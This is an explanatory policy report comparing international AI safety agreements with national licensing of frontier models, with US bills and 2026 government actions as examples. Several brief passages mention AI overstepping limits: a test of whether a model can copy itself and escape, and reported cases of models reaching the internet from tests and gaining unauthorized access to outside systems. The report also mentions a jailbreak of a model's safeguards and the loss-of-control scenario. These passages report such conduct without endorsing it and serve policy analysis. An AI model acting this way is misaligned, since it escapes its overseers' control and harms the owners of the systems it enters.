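# International Agreements and National Licensing for Frontier AI Safety: A Comparison

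## What are the two approaches, and what problem does each address?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies, researchers and governments have proposed two kinds of rules to prevent these models from causing very large harm. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission from a national government before it trains or releases a covered model, which the government can later withdraw. Under an international agreement, states make commitments to one another about how they will develop or use AI. Some are legally binding treaties, and others are statements of intent.

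### The harms at issue

Both kinds of proposal respond to roughly the same worries. One is misuse, such as someone using a capable model to break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that experts disagree about how likely or near such scenarios are, though some believe they could end in human extinction.

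The evidence so far is stronger for misuse. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could independently find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led a White House committed to deregulation to consider government review of models before release.

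Competition makes both dangers worse. Safety testing takes time, and a company that spends three months on it may lose customers to one that spends two weeks. States are also tempted to cut testing short when they fear falling behind a rival. Licensing can limit this race among companies in one country because they must all satisfy the same regulator. It does nothing to slow competitors abroad, and fear of them may make the regulator reluctant to refuse a license.

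### Why rules so often count training compute

Any rule for frontier AI needs a way to identify the models it covers, preferably before they exist. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need about 16,000 years to complete that run. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

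A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. It has a practical advantage over a rule about dangerous abilities because a developer can estimate compute in advance but often discovers what a model can do only after training, or even after release. More compute also tends to mean a more capable model. Compute is physical, requiring chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, and few firms can supply the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

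Lawmakers have set different compute thresholds for regulation. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's S.B. 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Treaty drafts tend to set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report that the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed regulating from 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI from 10²⁵. The 10²¹ threshold would cover GPT-2, a 2019 model that Belfield puts at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

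Compute is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss a small but dangerous model. It can also cover too many models. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. CSIS found only three in Epoch's data in May 2026, but that count excludes models without a compute estimate, and developers often keep the figure private. A regulator would have to require developers to report it, and would also need the power to change the threshold or designate individual models below it, as the EU's AI Office can.

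### How far a national government can go

National rules form a scale, from telling the public about risks to asking permission to begin.

| Step | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety practices and report serious incidents | California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Notification | Tell the government about a large training run | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025 |
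| Audit | Let an outsider examine whether it meets a stated standard | Illinois S.B. 315 |
| Approval before release | Wait for a regulator's consent before offering the model | Review of new drugs |
| License to train | Get permission before training starts, and keep it | Licensing of nuclear reactors |

Disclosure requirements have been the easiest to pass. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, and found that all of them have developers write a safety plan, assess risks, reduce them and publish the plan in some form. Under S.B. 53, a developer typically has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Audit requirements have been harder to pass, and lawmakers removed outside evaluation from both S.B. 53 and RAISE, though Illinois kept it.

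The biggest change comes between audit and approval. Up to that point, a developer can go ahead unless the government finds a reason to object. Once approval is required, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it, so the developer carries the burden of proof. It would probably meet that burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

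A license to train moves the decision earlier still. Some harms can occur before release. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and a system might escape control inside its developer's own network. Belfield expects governments to introduce this requirement gradually. Companies would first have to notify the regulator before a training run, later submit a risk assessment as well, and eventually obtain approval, as they must for rocket launches and certain high-risk biology experiments. Governments could also make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance. None of this would be legally unusual in the United States. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* notes that federal agencies already license radio spectrum, nuclear reactors, aircraft and commercial fishing.

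### How far states can bind one another

Commitments between states vary in strength in a similar way. The weakest is a declaration, in which governments state shared concerns or principles without taking on legal duties. A framework convention is stronger. It is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific obligations to later agreements, called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way, as does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject.

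A treaty can also set the hard limits itself. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a compute threshold. Above that threshold, government institutes in different countries would oversee audits and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Such a treaty could start with only some countries. PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the EU.

The more demanding international proposals would create a body with inspectors, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield's version for AI would monitor individual companies and data centers. Robert Trager and colleagues instead propose certifying whole countries on whether they enforce international standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in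 AI products with uncertified ones. A few proposals go further and would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a certain size.

The two scales match only loosely. Within a country, a stricter rule usually means both more legal force and closer scrutiny of the developer. An international agreement can have one without the other. The Council of Europe convention binds its parties but does not provide for data center inspections, while two governments could in principle exchange inspectors under a non-binding deal.

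### The border, and the missing government

Under national licensing, a government can fine a company that trains a model without permission, shut the project down or take the company to court. The company cannot leave the country's jurisdiction just by giving notice. But the government's power ends at its border. Senator Lindsey Graham made both points to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at a hearing in May 2023. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Graham wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, but he added that Congress would never quite get this right without doing something about "the China part of it." Altman agreed that some controls had to have global effect.

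A country with a large market can regulate some foreign developers by imposing conditions on models sold there, as the EU does. But this gives it no power over developers who stay out of its market, and a model can do damage through the internet wherever its developer was licensed.

An international agreement can cover rival states. Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons researchers give for preferring one to domestic rules: the chip supply chain is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; the harms cross borders; and states competing without an agreement may neglect safety. The weakness of an agreement is that no government has authority over the states that sign it, so any of them can cheat or leave.

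Verification means finding out whether a party is following the rules, and enforcement means imposing consequences on a party that breaks them. According to a Quartz article on the IAEA as a model for AI, North Korea joined the agency in 1974, later expelled its inspectors, and left in 1994. It was clear even without inspectors that something was wrong, but the agency had no power to make North Korea return, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

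National regulators, by contrast, can have ample power to punish but no reliable way to tell who deserves it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. A regulator that had to approve or refuse a model based on such evaluations would have to rely on its own judgment, however strong its legal powers.

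### Where the ideas came from

Both proposals entered mainstream politics in May 2023, largely through OpenAI. At a Senate hearing on May 16, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license of a developer who broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. He told another senator that he had much more powerful future systems in mind, and that the models available then did not need a licensing agency. The AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested a safety review like the one for new drugs. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

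Altman told the senators that the United States should act first, but that "to be effective we do need something global," according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee AI efforts above a threshold of capability or computing resources. The agency would have authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into law.

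Brookings objected that licenses tend to protect existing holders, so the leading AI companies could be expected to favor licensing. As another reason for suspicion, it noted that nine days after his testimony, Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law.

The "IAEA for AI" won support from the UN Secretary-General and the Pope. Critics objected, in Belfield's summary, that states did not agree on the danger, that AI is software and harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA itself had failed. Belfield answers the second objection by arguing that a trained model may be intangible, but a frontier training run is a huge industrial project. This is a good answer as long as frontier models need such projects. Belfield concedes that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed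 that.

Governments took up the international approach in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting Bletchley Declaration committed participants, including China, to risk-based policies but provided for no inspectors or penalties. Interest in both international agreements and national licensing then faded. Later summits turned toward investment and adoption, and by May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his testimony two years earlier.

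Both ideas returned to the center of policy in 2026. The US government began to control some model releases without a licensing law, and by September senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly. International limits also returned to the agenda, partly because AI companies had begun to call for slower development.

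## What would a licensing regime for frontier AI require?

Several proposals written for the US Congress in 2026 use the word "license," but most would license auditors, and the companies that build the models would need no permission. A full licensing regime would require much more of both the company and the government.

A hypothetical developer called Larkspur can illustrate how the parts of a licensing regime fit together. It is an American start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $30 million. It wants to train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take roughly 35,000 H100 chips 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

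### What triggers the duty

Suppose Congress required a license for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Larkspur plans to use 9 × 10²⁵ for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each stage falls below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, adds the two together. A developer that decides on extra training only after seeing its first results can therefore cross the threshold partway through a project.

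The same bill shows how a financial threshold can exempt developers of very large models. Its stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, which have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past 36 months. Larkspur is exempt because it has spent enough but earned too little. Any laboratory that builds very large models but sells nothing would also be exempt. The revenue requirement makes sense if the aim is to spare small businesses, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

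Thresholds also become outdated. The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### Who decides

Larkspur's application could go to a new agency or an existing department. Either would need staff who can judge technical evidence, secure storage for trade secrets, and some independence from both the industry and the part of government that promotes its growth. The United States learned the need for independence with nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

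The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan circulated in June, would again combine promotion with oversight. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CAISI would measure national security risks and also "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI. This dual role would matter a great deal for a body that had to refuse licenses, but it matters less for CAISI because the draft mostly asks it to publish voluntary standards.

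A regulator could also leave the examination to private auditors and make the final decision itself. The government would then not need to hire hundreds of specialists at industry salaries. But the auditors would be paid by the companies they examine, so they would have to be regulated too.

### What the applicant has to show

Before training, Larkspur has no model to test, so its safety case would have to rest on results from smaller models, a forecast of the new model's abilities, and a plan for what happens if the forecast is wrong. Larkspur would also describe how it will protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It could show how the finished model behaves only after training. A workable regime would therefore probably grant permission in stages, first to train the model, then to use it inside the company, and finally to release it.

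The regulator also needs a standard for acceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose Larkspur's model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A regulator with a fixed ceiling of, say, 1 in 10,000 for a disaster of that size would refuse it. The choice between these standards could matter more than any other clause in the law, because a benefit test becomes easier to pass as models become more useful.

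Nobody can measure either number well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects disputed judgment calls to be unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but still wants the government to have the power to block models. The alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an OpenAI policy framework reads like a list of obligations but is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites." Licensing has prerequisites too. A law can require a test for loss of control from the day it takes effect, but someone must first develop a test that works.

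### What conditions come with the license

If the regulator approved Larkspur's model, the license would probably carry conditions. Larkspur might have to keep the weights on restricted computers, report incidents, or limit the most dangerous functions to customers it has checked. It would also have to seek approval again after a major change, since a model that was safe as a chatbot may not be safe once it can run commands on other computers.

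One newer idea is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require every frontier company to have them. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could notice when a company's safety practices don't work as described, which an auditor reading documents twice a year might miss.

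Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. His objection holds for voluntary arrangements, since a company can dismiss an evaluator it chose to admit. If Larkspur's license required it to give evaluators access, the company would risk losing the license by refusing.

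A license could also control how a developer uses a new model internally. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors without human involvement. Lifland estimates that this wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would delay it by about two weeks. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a waiting period of this length would be useful mostly as time for testing.

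### How the government suspends a license, and who hears the appeal

Suppose Larkspur releases its model and criminals begin using it to break into power companies' networks. A regulator must be able to suspend Larkspur's license within hours, while permanent revocation can wait for a hearing. The developer also needs some protection, because a mistaken suspension could bankrupt it.

No federal licensing bill has worked this out in detail, but the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act show what a procedure could look like. They apply to any developer that has trained a model above the threshold, including Larkspur:

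1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," and issues a provisional order. Larkspur gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. Larkspur has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, which lapses after 45 days at the latest.
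3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that as often as needed, each time with a new finding based on current facts.
4. Larkspur can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise, and the judge can overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Larkspur could thus be shut down for more than six weeks before a judge considered any claim other than a constitutional one. But the government has to keep proving its case, whereas under a license, a suspended developer would stay suspended until it showed that it had solved the problem.

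No revocation procedure can recall model weights once they have been published. If Larkspur had let anyone download its weights, the government could stop Larkspur but not the use of existing copies. A licensing authority would therefore have to treat open release as irreversible and settle every question about it beforehand.

### Proposals that would license developers

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues set out much of this design in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, and proposed three things: safety standards, registration and reporting so that the government can see what companies are doing, and a way to make companies comply. One option for enforcing compliance was to require a license to release a frontier model, and potentially also to develop one. Another was to give a supervisor enforcement powers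 without requiring companies to get permission in advance.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, goes much further. It proposes that each country create a national AI regulator to license large training runs and large data centers. Some new applications of a licensed model would need their own approval. Before a run, the developer would have to register its technical details, predict the model's capabilities and explain how it could shut the model down. Larkspur would need permission before training began, and so would the owner of the chips. Licensing the data center gives the regulator another way to catch a developer who never applied.

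Congress has been more cautious. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for a licensing regime in 2023, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would not require a license. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require a model to pass the tests, so Larkspur could fail every one and still deploy. It would also leave state laws in place.

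### Proposals that would license auditors

Under both House texts of 2026, the government would license auditors rather than developers. These auditors, called "independent verification organizations", would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The June draft applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP from companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, and defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million. Its sections on frontier AI cover disclosure, audits, whistleblowers and state law, but not emergency orders.

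The FRONTIER Act adds those orders but narrows the licensed-auditor requirement to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. The auditor reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months, and the developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers below this tier need only a yearly audit by a competent outsider, who does not need a license.

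One clause of the bill requires large developers to register, but not to obtain a license. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current statement with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no safety evidence, and the bill gives the department no grounds for refusing it. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

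The other penalties are heavier. A developer that breaks the audit or reporting rules can owe up to $1 million per violation per day. For the smallest company in the top tier, that is about a fifth of its average daily revenue. Defying an emergency order can cost ten times as much, and anyone who does so willfully risks up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so no state could license Larkspur. The federal government would not license it either. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. The bill would make the emergency procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

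### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has proposed several versions of the law it wants. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for "surgical" preemption, under which federal law would displace state law only on the specific safety functions it covers.

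In October, Politico published a weaker bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. Evaluators would have needed no license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic then called "not precise enough." In December, Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026).

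By then Amodei had published a stronger outline in his essay of November 30, which proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a way to pace the frontier. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Companies would assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and a government agency or an organization it licenses would test the model. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release, internal use or training itself without having to prove that disaster was imminent.

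The outline also gives states and courts a larger role. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would keep existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but would accept federal preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

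Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination of testing and pacing "something close to a license to train." How close it comes depends on whether Larkspur could start training unless the agency objected, or would have to wait for the agency's consent. A bill based on the outline would have to specify which.

| Proposal | Who needs a license | Who decides | When the government can stop a model |
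|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers, under one option | A regulator | Before release, potentially before development |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developers, large data centers and some applications | A national AI regulator | Before training |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody | Energy Department | When the developer does not comply with the testing program |
| Great American AI Act draft | Auditors | Licensed auditors assess; CAISI analyzes their reports | No emergency-order section |
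| FRONTIER Act | Auditors | Secretary of Commerce | When catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's October bill | Nobody | A court | When the government shows imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers | A government agency | When risk is unacceptable, including during training |

None of these is law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US AI legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Bills from the old Congress expire when the new one begins, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

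### Would licensing protect the companies that already lead?

Brookings suspects that the leading companies like licensing because it keeps competitors out. Licensing favors incumbents because a safety case costs about the same whether a company has ten million customers or none, which makes it a greater burden for newcomers. Incumbents also help write the standards, since they employ many of the people who understand the subject.

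For models of this size, however, the cost of compliance may be minor. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, Larkspur's training run would cost about $170 million. A $10 million safety case would add 6 percent, which is unlikely to decide whether Larkspur enters the market. But if the threshold were as low as 10²¹ FLOP, the paperwork could cost far more than the training.

Delay is a more serious objection, because a six-month wait for approval that Google could easily survive might ruin a start-up. The law could set deadlines for decisions, but an understaffed regulator might then reject any application it had not finished reviewing. License conditions would also favor companies that keep their weights private, because a company that publishes its weights cannot promise to withdraw a model. Licensing would therefore probably hurt open-weight developers most. They are often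 the leading firms' cheapest competitors, so this would help the leading firms, although there may be good safety reasons for it.

Another charge is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began supporting regulation only once his company was ahead. Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly leading. This is a fair defense of his motives, but a rule can protect incumbents whatever its author intended. Amodei's proposals seem to have mixed effects on incumbents. A waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities would bind the leader first and let others catch up, but blocking models whose safety lags behind their capabilities would favor companies that already have large safety teams.

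Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Anthropic too, noting that it was winning the race while preparing to go public. Some people reject licensing on these grounds, but he draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks a race among a few unrestrained companies produces the worst outcomes and the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. If he is right, the danger of capture is a reason to give the decision to a government body with its own experts and funding.

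Licensing only auditors does not avoid capture. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the government to revoke an auditor's license if a model the auditor verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had warned about the problem and proposed an adequate fix. The bill also shields auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may persuade more firms to enter a new and risky market but reduces the financial risk of doing a careless audit.

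### Is release the wrong moment to intervene?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in May 2026 that testing before release is the wrong point of control. His argument has considerable merit, because a test examines one version of a model under laboratory conditions. Customers then connect the model to other software, train it further and find uses that nobody tested. A test at release also does nothing about harms that occur while the model is still inside the company.

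A one-time test at release therefore looks inadequate. But release is the last point at which the developer can withhold the model from everyone, and for open weights no later control can replace a test at that point. The objection supports adding controls before and after release more than it supports removing the test at release. Some proposals already add such controls. The FRONTIER Act covers risks from internal use, and Amodei would start risk assessments when training begins.

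Lifland would make the main control a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, rather than a rule about individual models. A cap does not require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe. According to Parekh, Amodei considered such a cap but now favors thresholds based on capability because they reward companies for making models safer. The choice depends on how reliably tests can tell safe models from dangerous ones, since capability thresholds are meant to stop only the dangerous ones. If the tests are unreliable, a cap would slow everyone but would at least be easier to apply consistently.

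## How have license-like controls worked so far?

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a new model from the general public until the Trump administration agreed to its release. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases much as it would with a license, but through pressure or powers under other laws. Several US states, the European Union and China have written rules for AI developers, but only China's work much like a license.

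### From Mythos to the June executive order

The administration had spent more than a year dismantling AI rules when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. CSIS recounts that soon afterwards the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of a possible order that would let companies release models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe."

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Officials were not blocking releases at that point, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the version he signed on June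 2 as scaled back.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model." Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners," which the government would help choose.

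One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The clause was narrower than it seemed, because it did not change the government's powers under other laws.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much administrative machinery it created. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the framework could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. The criteria do look narrow, since they would apparently not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

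### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from two of its models. Fable 5 was a public product with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 was a related model for cybersecurity work. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, and the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company cut off every customer, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department and called the ban unprecedented.

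The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry.

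This argument is strong if the facts are right, but they come from the company whose product was at stake. It is harder to dispute that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Officials may have learned something new afterwards, which would be a legitimate reason for a recall, but Anthropic's participation in the tests did not protect it from one.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

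Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable's hacking abilities harder to abuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the controls would be lifted, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a technology reaches someone who should not have it. Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from either phrase how to avoid similar restrictions.

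### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this, and chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* connects these events and argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

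No public document shows that the administration threatened OpenAI, and it may not have needed to. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order, and a 12-day delay was minor by comparison. This episode resembles ordinary licensing more closely than any other event of 2026. The developer presented its model before launch, officials limited who could have it, and the public got it after officials consented.

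### A finished framework that stayed secret

The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right urged its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the text (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

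The framework was still unpublished on October 13, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question matters to allies such as the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that some large companies have seen the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that know the tests can prepare for them during training, while others may not learn that their model is covered until it is ready to launch.

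### The White House Accord

The administration's next move relied much less on controlling releases. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outsider. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The accord specifically covers models that break into computer systems without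 anyone intending it. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The steps in the accord are not legally required. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing," according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

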